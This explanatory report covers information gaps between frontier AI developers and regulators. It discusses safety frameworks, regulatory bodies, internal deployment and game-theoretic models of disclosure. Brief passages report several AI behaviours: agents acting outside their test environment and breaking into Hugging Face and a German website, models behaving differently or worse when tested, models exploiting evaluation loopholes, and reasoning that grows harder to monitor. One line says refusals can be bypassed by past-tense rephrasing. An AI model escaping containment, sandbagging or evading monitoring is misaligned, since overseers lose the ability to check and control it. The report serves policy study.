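# Stakeholder participation and unequal knowledge in the making of rules for AI risk

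## Who makes rules for AI risk and who holds the knowledge

Governments that want to limit the dangers of advanced AI have to write rules for systems they did not build and often cannot inspect. The companies that build those systems know much more about them, so officials ask the companies for help, and they also hear from researchers, security agencies, civil society groups and members of the public. All of these are *stakeholders*, meaning people or bodies that affect AI rules or are affected by them. The central companies are *frontier developers*, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They can teach regulators the most, and they also stand to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on what the rules require.

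### One release decision

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to decide whether a new model called Astra was safe enough to release. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first to reach the level it labels Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. The label comes from the company's *safety framework*, a document in which a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI had released Astra with stronger safeguards by 4 September.

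OpenAI knew the most about this decision. Its staff had the model, the training data, the raw test results and experience using Astra inside the company. They had also written the threshold and judged whether Astra crossed it.

Regulators knew less than AI companies, and how much less depended on the jurisdiction. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explained that the EU AI Office, the European Commission's enforcer for AI models, had been able to demand documents and access to models since 2 August. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, relied on voluntary agreements with companies. Under both arrangements, officials have to know what to ask about. In July, two OpenAI models acting on their own outside their test environment had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese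 business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

An outside researcher had to work mainly from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public account of its tests. It includes sections on work by two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) highlighted two findings. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and had built working attacks on them. The model had also become substantially harder to monitor by reading its written reasoning. A careful reader can learn a lot from such a card, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through the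 one for Astra's successor section by section. But no reader can see any tests the company may have left out, or rerun all the ones it included.

A citizen may never have used Astra but still rely on a bank or hospital whose software a model like it could attack. That person's knowledge of the model came from the news. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had paused Astra a month earlier because it triggered safety protocols, and had now released it. Readers could not tell from this report whether the new safeguards were good enough.

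Economists call it an *information asymmetry* when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another lacks. OpenAI, as the developer, knows much more than security agencies or hospital staff about what the model can do. But security agencies know things about attackers and weak points in national networks that OpenAI does not, and hospital staff know best what an outage would do to their patients.

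### From broad statement to binding rule

A *governing principle* is a general statement of what AI developers must do or avoid, from which officials can derive detailed rules. One example is "Test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it." This principle is easy to agree to because it doesn't specify who runs the tests, which abilities count as dangerous, or what result should stop a release. Such principles appear in documents that vary widely in how binding they are.

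Broad statements are among the weakest rules. In 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England issued the Bletchley Declaration, which doesn't require any company to do anything differently. In it, they agreed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", as quoted in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to keep. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work,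 and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase CBS News used in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), but the accord is not legally binding.

A *code of practice* is more detailed, and usually tells companies how to meet a standard set elsewhere. The EU has one on marking AI-generated content, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed it. Signing is optional, but the duty behind the code is a binding rule. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and deepfakes to carry clear labels. A company that fails to mark such content can face a fine of €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies that don't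 sign the code have to find another way to comply.

A rule can be legally binding without being precise. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to take measures against the loss of human control, but this requirement is nearly as broad as a non-binding declaration, so someone still has to decide which measures are sufficient.

Commitments can also become binding over time. According to the White House accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". This has begun to happen with safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily, but some US states now have laws about them.

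### Why regulators consult the companies they regulate

Officials usually cite information, legitimacy and compliance as their reasons for letting a company help write the rules it will have to obey.

The most obvious reason to involve AI developers in making rules is that they have information regulators need. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, openly relies on this reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026; lead writer Scott Singer), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because frontier developers hold much of the relevant expertise, the state leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Time pressure is another reason. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can lock in rules that do not work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. Asking developers,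 who already have the test results, is often the quickest way to get some evidence.

Legitimacy is about who had a say. People have more reason to accept a rule if those who must live with it could speak before officials settled it, and this calls for a different guest list. The *International AI Safety Report* went out for review to 18 companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them, and to about 30 civil society organisations, while its independent writers kept full discretion over the text. (It makes no policy recommendations, which probably made that easier to arrange.)

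Participation also helps with compliance. A company that helped draft a rule knows what the rule means, has had a chance to say which requirements it cannot meet, and will find it harder to plead ignorance later. This is especially important for a small regulator that cannot check every company.

The three reasons can support different kinds of participation. A closed meeting with engineers from four developers might be the best way to learn how a model behaves, but it would not make the rule more legitimate to anyone who wasn't there.

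The standard worry is *regulatory capture*, the shaping of public rules to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. It can happen without bribery. Officials who learn about a risk mostly from the companies may come to see it as the companies do, and regulators and companies hire from the same small pool of experts. For example, since finishing their work on *Trust but Verify*, one co-author has gone to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI. These moves don't mean that anyone bent the advice, but the people who check the companies are often former colleagues of the people who work for them.

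When the governor of Illinois, JB Pritzker, signed a frontier AI law in July 2026, he blamed the lack of a federal one on people in Washington who are "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). California's law lost safety and liability provisions after the tech industry lobbied, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. In cases like that, it is hard to tell from outside whether lawmakers dropped a provision because lobbyists have power over them or because the lobbyists told them, truthfully, that it would not work.

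### Hidden information and hidden action

Talk of "the knowledge gap" tends to run together two problems that need different remedies. (Economists study them under the names adverse selection and moral hazard.)

*Hidden information* concerns what a model can do, such as whether Astra could break into a particular hospital's network. An outsider with access to the model, enough computing power and enough skill could in principle find this out by testing.

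*Hidden action* concerns how carefully the developer works, including whether staff ran the tests properly or rushed them to meet a launch date, whether anyone reads the monitoring logs, and whether a thief could copy the model's files. An outsider could have complete access to the finished model and learn almost nothing about any of this.

The Hugging Face intrusion involved both the capability of OpenAI's models, which were able to break in, and the conduct of OpenAI, which may or may not have taken reasonable care to contain them. A company's blog post about the break-in is much better evidence of what the models could do than of how careful OpenAI was.

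The natural remedies for hidden information are testing, access to models and disclosure of results. Hidden action calls for audits of how a company works, safe ways for insiders to speak, and penalties large enough to deter carelessness. The European Commission has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, alongside a complaints tool open to the public. The White House accord, with its auditors and board committees, is also meant to address hidden action. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies comply.

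Sometimes nobody has the relevant knowledge. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than before, even for OpenAI's own staff. When neither the developer nor the regulator has the knowledge, they need better tests, because forcing the developer to disclose everything it knows will not help much.

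### The main public bodies

**CAISSI**, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), and took its present name in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks both leading unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities and acting as industry's main point of contact in government. Giving one body both tasks is a concern for anyone worried about capture by industry. ABC News reported that the centre has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and that it has stopped publishing its research.

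**The UK AI Security Institute** started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in 2025. The British government set it up to do research and test models, not to regulate. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's. It tested Astra for alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) and for how well people can monitor it.

**The EU AI Office**, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit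 has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The most recent is Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Even in California, much of the substance is still undecided. Ziosi and co-authors list as open questions which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports.

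### What the evidence has to answer

1. How large is the gap between what developers know and what governments know, and why does it exist? A shortage of staff, a lack of legal access and plain secrecy would each need a different repair.
2. What do conflicting interests do to agreement on governing principles? They might block it, or weaken it, or leave everyone agreeing to words vague enough to mean nothing.
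3. What makes trust warranted? Officials can trust a careless developer and distrust a careful one, so a finding that trust has gone up is not yet a finding that anyone has earned it.

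## Measurements of what developers know and governments do not

Nobody can count the facts a company keeps to itself, so the figures on the knowledge gap are indirect. They cover what it costs to build a model, what governments spend on studying one, and what companies must report by law. They explain fairly well why officials know less than developers, but are much less useful for estimating the size of the gap.

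### What developers keep inside the company

Bengio and colleagues list three things that developers know and outsiders mostly don't: what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model performed in their own tests.

Training data shapes what a model can do. Researchers have found that filtering material on biological threats out of the data can keep a model from learning it. If an outside tester asks a model how to grow a dangerous pathogen and gets a refusal, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the information or has only been trained to withhold it. A developer who knows what was in the data has a better chance of telling. The distinction matters because people can get around some trained refusals just by rephrasing the request in the past tense.

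The history of a model's problems is also useful, because outsiders test the finished product and don't see that history. Staff know whether a bad behaviour disappeared the first time they tried to remove it or kept coming back. Similarly, if a company runs fifty tests and publishes thirty, outsiders cannot tell whether the other twenty results were dull or alarming.

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this private. Bengio and colleagues mention intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the model. Attackers could use a detailed account of how testers got past a safeguard. But Bengio and colleagues add that withholding details about training data can hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping information private for a good reason or to conceal something.

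These reasons count much more against publishing the information than against giving it to a regulator in confidence. Rivals can't copy a training method that only a few officials have seen. The main argument for withholding it from those officials is that they might not be able to protect it.

### Why governments cannot find out for themselves

The most basic cause of the gap is that private companies own the models and most of the means of making them. Scientists normally check a surprising result by repeating the work, but training one of the best models costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if this continues. A $200 million model would cost 20 years of CAISSI's entire $10 million annual budget.

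Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sees this as an advantage for governments that may one day want to restrain AI development, because they have fewer places to watch. Barnett also points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running the finished model takes only a few. To test a company's model, a government therefore needs the company's permission but not its resources.

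Even government agencies with an obvious need for a model can lack access to it. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the White House hurriedly set up a task force after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, IFP says, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still couldn't use the model.

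Governments also compete with companies for people. Barnett notes that fairly few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, and AI companies can offer them salaries and shares that a civil service cannot match. Hiring people who have worked at the companies is the quickest way to bring inside knowledge into government, but it can fail even when a candidate accepts the job. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, as the centre was then called. According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, the department chose someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, cited press reports in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that the White House had ousted Burns four days into the job. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's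 hostility toward Burns's former employer. Hiring from AI companies also carries a risk of capture by the industry, but ruling out everyone who has worked there would exclude most candidates with inside knowledge of frontier models.

The speed of AI progress is another cause, because what officials learn soon goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates the share of assigned research tasks that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, that share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

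Lawmakers can also write outdated knowledge into a rule. Under some current rules, how strictly a model is regulated depends on how much computing power was used to train it. Developers have since become much better at improving a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, and a threshold based on training can miss that improvement.

Requests for information that developers treat as trade secrets have had limited success. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. Both companies sent some, but neither reply met the standard the members had asked for, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Casar isn't a neutral judge, since he announced a bill to ban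 artificial superintelligence the same week (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). Still, the companies decided how much to send, because a letter from members of Congress doesn't compel an answer.

### What CAISSI can afford

In its November report, OpenAI put its median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. CAISSI's entire budget would cover a year of AI use for about 17 such researchers, with nothing left for salaries. The British institute's budget, about eight times as large, would cover about 133.

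This is only an illustration. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its real costs are lower. CAISSI might have to pay closer to the list price unless the companies gave it free access. A testing centre that relies on free access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. The budget also limits staff. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

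Members of both parties seem to agree that this is too little. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has said the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, and that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers it would benefit from more resources. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved Obernolte's bill to write the centre into law and authorise funding for it. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

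More money would not have solved the leadership problem. After Burns, the Commerce Department appointed Chris Fall, who resigned in July after about three months. The director of NIST, the centre's parent body, took over as acting director less than a month into his own job. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported then that the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but it still had not done so in November.

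Administration officials also told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they put a new executive order into effect, according to unnamed sources in a June Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre has published at least one assessment since then, a July report on the Chinese model Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, which Khanna's letter cites.

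Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) argued that open findings help the many researchers and testing organisations outside government, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. CAISI's staff can still learn about models during the pause, but those who relied on its reports lose access to new findings. They include academics, smaller companies and probably the officials in California, New York and Illinois who have to apply their states' AI laws.

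Outsiders also have less reason to trust what the centre releases. Officially, it is a research unit that reports directly to the NIST director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear that the centre could soften its findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

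The British institute is a useful comparison for CAISI, its American counterpart, because neither is a regulator. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* looked at the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable. They list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Legal power can't explain the difference, so the likelier reasons are money, staff and connections (the British institute's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser). But the companies decide what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have reported findings that they left out or that the government classified. The documents are therefore decent evidence that the British institute is good at this work, but weaker evidence that CAISI knows little.

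### Models used only inside a company

Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything available to the public. Outsiders who study the public models are therefore often studying older, less capable ones.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examine what happens when a developer uses an AI system for work inside its own company. They call this *internal deployment* and distinguish it from development, when the system isn't yet doing useful work. Internal deployment is already widespread. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code.

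The internal version of a model can be riskier than the public one. Companies often remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because the users are employees and an unrestricted model is more useful to researchers. They may also let the internal model read confidential code, write experimental code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

Outsiders also have far fewer ways to notice a problem with a system that a company uses only internally. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors look for faults, so a regulator can learn a lot without asking the company anything. An internal system produces none of these signals, but it can still affect the public because companies use such systems to design their next models, including those they will later sell.

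Kwon and Casper compared how two laws already in force or signed, the EU's rules and a bill in the US Congress treated internal use at the start of 2026. (Illinois passed its law later.)

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What must the company provide? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models | Probably, with a narrow exception for systems that serve only scientific research | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; a detailed report on a model only when it goes on the market | The company decides which changes are large enough to require a new assessment |
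| California's SB 53 | Yes, but key terms such as "extensively" have no definition | Confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days | Nobody independent checks the summaries, and officials don't see the test data behind them |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined terms | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of the developer | Officials learn who the developers are, but not which internal systems they run |
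| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Not enforceably, until the company releases the system | Code, training data and the model itself, on request | Officials must already know which company to investigate |

The federal bill looks like the strongest of these on paper, since officials could ask for the model itself. But it also has the clearest version of the problem that worries Kwon and Casper most, which is that "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". Officials need some reason to look at a particular company before they can use their power, and they have none if the company keeps its system in-house.

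Regulators in other dangerous industries avoid this circular problem by collecting information routinely, before anything looks wrong. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial plans and results before and during testing. The quarterly summaries in California and New York are a much weaker version of this, because the company writes the summary and the state has no independent way to verify it.

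Kwon and Casper worked from legal texts, so their paper shows what regulators could demand but not how much any regulator has missed. The EU's position has also improved since they wrote it, because the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

### What disclosure would leave out

There are several reasons to doubt that secrecy is the whole problem, so lawmakers might not solve it by making companies hand over everything they know.

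Bengio and colleagues explain that developers cannot always predict what a model will do before they train it, and often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Engineers in older safety-critical industries can quantify how reliable a system is, but nobody can yet quantify the chance that an AI model will behave in a specific harmful way. Testing doesn't solve this problem, partly because models sometimes perform worse when they are being tested.

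Developers can be slow to notice what their models have already done. In May 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. The public heard about it on 4 September, when Reuters reported, as Irwin recounts, that OpenAI officials had "learned of the incident weeks ago" and kept it quiet. If those dates are right, OpenAI was unaware of the break-in at first, then knew about it for weeks without disclosing it. A duty to disclose would have helped only after OpenAI found out, which better monitoring inside the company would have helped it do sooner.

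Officials may also be unable to use the information they receive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from American courts' use of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The sentencing tool, COMPAS, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its method is secret but simple, and it does only marginally better than untrained volunteers. Anyone with statistical training could assess the method if a court ordered the company to reveal it, so disclosure would solve most of the problem.

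Rost argues that frontier models are hard to understand in a different way. Some of them behave differently when they detect a test, so an inspector with the complete model and every training log could still not know how it would act outside the test. The difficulty grows when an AI system also takes part in the process meant to govern it, because officials then depend on the system they are checking.

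The evidence for this pattern is thin. Rost alone rated all six arrangements, using criteria Rost had also developed, and offers the result as a hypothesis for others to test. Rost also acknowledges that the most capable systems happen to come under the newest and weakest rules, so the trouble at that end of the scale may come from poor institutions rather than from the models being hard to understand. The FDA, which Rost rates highly for accountability, has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, but most are narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess. It had not authorised any that use generative AI, so it is hard to know whether a well-run agency with strong powers would cope with a frontier model.

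Disclosure can still be useful even if Rost is right. Officials need to know when a model behaves differently under test, and the developer is usually the first to find out. OpenAI, for example, publicly reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. That report gives a regulator a reason not to rely on monitoring the model's reasoning, even though it doesn't make the monitoring any easier.

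Governments have also missed things that nobody was hiding. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted many of the trends now shaping AI, such as its growing demand for energy, years in advance, but that the federal government lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to do so. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, similarly argues that no federal institution has enough flexibility, scale and technical depth, and proposes a new national laboratory. Both organisations are arguing for bigger budgets, so they have reason to stress the shortage. But if they are even partly right, some of the gap between what developers and governments know would remain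 even if every company published everything.

### What developers don't know

Governments have knowledge that companies lack, particularly about attackers, and they use some of it to test models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that tests AI models for national security risks, with experts from the National Security Agency, the defence, energy and homeland security departments, and the National Institutes of Health. Staff at these agencies can recognise a dangerous answer that would look harmless to a software engineer.

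In 2026 the US government made more of this knowledge secret. On 2 June, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the national cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. As Budd's letter explains, these agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers. A company could therefore know its own test results without knowing how its model did on the government's test.

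There are sensible reasons to keep the tests secret. If they were public, developers could train their models to pass them, and hostile governments could learn which attacks worry American officials most. But the secrecy extends beyond the tests. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about it and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Members of the public who want to know how their government tests these models now have trouble getting information from officials, as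 officials do from companies.

People affected by AI know things that AI companies and government agencies don't, because some harms appear only when ordinary people use a system. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet scored about the same as the originals on standard tests. Another study, covering more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found that models with strong test scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. A nurse or a patient might notice such a failure long before it appears in a company's test results.

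Companies see some of this in their records of what users type, but they have much less information about people who never used the product. A woman whose neighbour uses an AI tool to make fake sexual images of her isn't a customer of the company that built the tool, and its records won't show what happened to her at work afterwards. She may not know which tool the neighbour used, so she can't easily complain to the right company. The people writing the rules will learn about her experience only if she has some way to tell them or if they ask.

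## Models of expert advice, disclosure and bargaining

When a company tells a regulator how dangerous its AI system is, both know that the answer will affect how strict the rules are. Economists have studied this kind of exchange since the early 1980s, using simple mathematical models in which one person knows something, another has to make a decision, and the two want different things. These models help identify what must be true for an argument to hold, including the common argument that a regulator who consults more people will know more. They are not evidence of how any particular company behaves.

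### Advice that nobody can check

*Cheap talk* is a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. A developer engages in cheap talk when it assures officials that a new model is low-risk without giving them evidence. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from such statements.

Suppose an AI model's risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and the regulator doesn't. The regulator chooses how strict to be, also between 0 and 1, and wants strictness to equal risk. The developer wants strictness to be lower than risk by an amount b, which measures the conflict between them. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the strictness chosen and the strictness it wants, so doubling the gap makes the loss four times as large.

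If b = 0.1 and the regulator believed every figure it was given, a developer with a risk of 0.7 would say 0.6 and get exactly the strictness it wanted. A regulator who expected this would add 0.1 to every figure, but the developer would then say 0.5, so the regulator cannot believe any exact figure.

A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the developer says only whether risk is below or above some cutoff, a. The regulator's best response is a/2, the middle of the lower range, if the developer says "below", and (1 + a)/2 if it says "above". For the developer to be honest on both sides of the cutoff, it must like the two responses equally when risk is exactly at the cutoff. Its preferred strictness there, a − b, must therefore lie halfway between them, which gives a = 0.5 + 2b.

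With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.7, and the regulator sets strictness at 0.35 or 0.85. A developer with a risk of 0.8 would like a strictness of 0.7, which is much closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so the developer admits that its risk is above the cutoff. The remaining variance in the regulator's estimate averages 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice.

"Below 0.7" is a vague statement because it is the one the developer would like the regulator to believe. "Above 0.7" goes against the developer's interest, so it can be more precise. By this logic, OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached its Critical level should tell officials more than an announcement that some other model had not. (The logic is weaker if a company also gains from looking powerful, since an admission of danger can double as an advertisement.)

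When b reaches 0.25, the cutoff reaches 1 and the developer can't say anything credible. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that in every equilibrium, where neither party gains by changing its behaviour alone, the informed party reveals only which range the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the listener does better as the two parties' preferences get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, but the theorem itself is correct.

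Letting the developer choose the strictness is another option. The table compares it with taking advice.

| Conflict of interest (b) | Distinct statements the regulator can believe | Regulator's average loss when taking advice | Regulator's average loss if the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.083 | 0.052 |
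| 0.40 | none | 0.083 | 0.117 |

At b = 0.1, the regulator does better by letting the developer decide. The developer will choose a rule that is too lax by at most 0.1, whereas a regulator who relies on cheap talk can miss by as much as 0.35. This is probably the best formal argument for California's approach, in which frontier developers design their own risk management. But the argument holds only if the conflict of interest is modest, and a regulator may not know how large it is. At b = 0.4, the regulator would do better to ignore the developer and set strictness at 0.5 every time. The squared losses also treat a rule that is too lax as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount, which is hard to accept if the risk is a catastrophe.

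The developer also loses when it can't prove what it says. Its average loss is 0.041 with cheap talk, but would be 0.01 if it could prove the true risk. A developer that expects to be asked about many AI systems therefore has a reason to want a way to prove its claims, even though it would sometimes prefer to hide a particular result. Dealing with the same regulator repeatedly can also make honesty worthwhile, but the model here includes only one meeting.

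### What a second adviser adds

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) examines when consulting more people helps to counter a biased adviser. It adds a second expert who also knows the exact risk. The two experts speak publicly, one after the other, and everyone knows how biased each of them is.

If both experts are biased in the same direction, such as two developers who want weaker rules, the regulator learns no more from hearing both than from hearing the less biased one alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, hearing both helps unless both are extremists, in which case neither reveals anything. Hearing an extremist last also removes the benefit.

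An opponent can keep a developer honest. In a simple example, a civil society group has its own testers, who know the true risk. The group wants strictness set 0.1 above that risk, and the developer wants it 0.1 below. The regulator announces that it will accept the developer's figure unless the group objects, in which case it will add 0.2 to it.

Suppose the true risk is 0.6 and the developer reports it truthfully. The group wants strictness of 0.7. It gets 0.6 if it stays quiet and 0.8 if it objects, and both are equally far from 0.7, so it gains nothing by objecting. If the developer instead reports 0.5, the group objects, the regulator sets strictness at 0.7, and the developer is worse off than if it had told the truth.

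But the developer can beat this procedure with a bigger lie. If it says 0.3, the group still objects because it prefers 0.5. The regulator then sets 0.5, which is what the developer wanted. Krishna and Morgan prove more generally that two biased experts who each speak once never reveal everything. In the later published version, *A Model of Expertise* (2001), they show that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can bring out the full truth when the experts have opposing biases.

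Rules usually cover several issues at once, which can make advisers more useful. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when there are multiple advisers and multiple issues, the decision-maker can generally learn everything the advisers know, however large the conflicts of interest. The decision-maker does this by asking each adviser about something on which that adviser has no reason to lie.

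Suppose a model's cyber risk is 0.7 and its biological risk is 0.4. The developer wants both rules weaker by 0.1. A security agency wants the cyber rule stricter by 0.2 but has no bias about the biological one. The regulator asks the agency for the total of the two risks, asks the developer how much of it is cyber risk, and treats the rest as biological risk.

If the agency reports 1.1, the developer can make one rule weaker only by making the other stricter by the same amount. It wants both rules weakened equally, so the true split suits it best. Once the developer has reported the cyber risk, the agency can change only the biological rule, and it wants that rule to match the true risk. Both therefore report honestly, and they would even if the developer wanted the rules ten times weaker.

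An earlier abstract of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* gives sufficient conditions for this to work. The advisers report simultaneously, their losses grow with the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal, and their biases point in different directions (technically, their ideal points are linearly independent). Two developers who both want the two rules weakened equally fail the last condition. They would report honestly on how to divide strictness between the rules, but not on how strict the rules should be overall.

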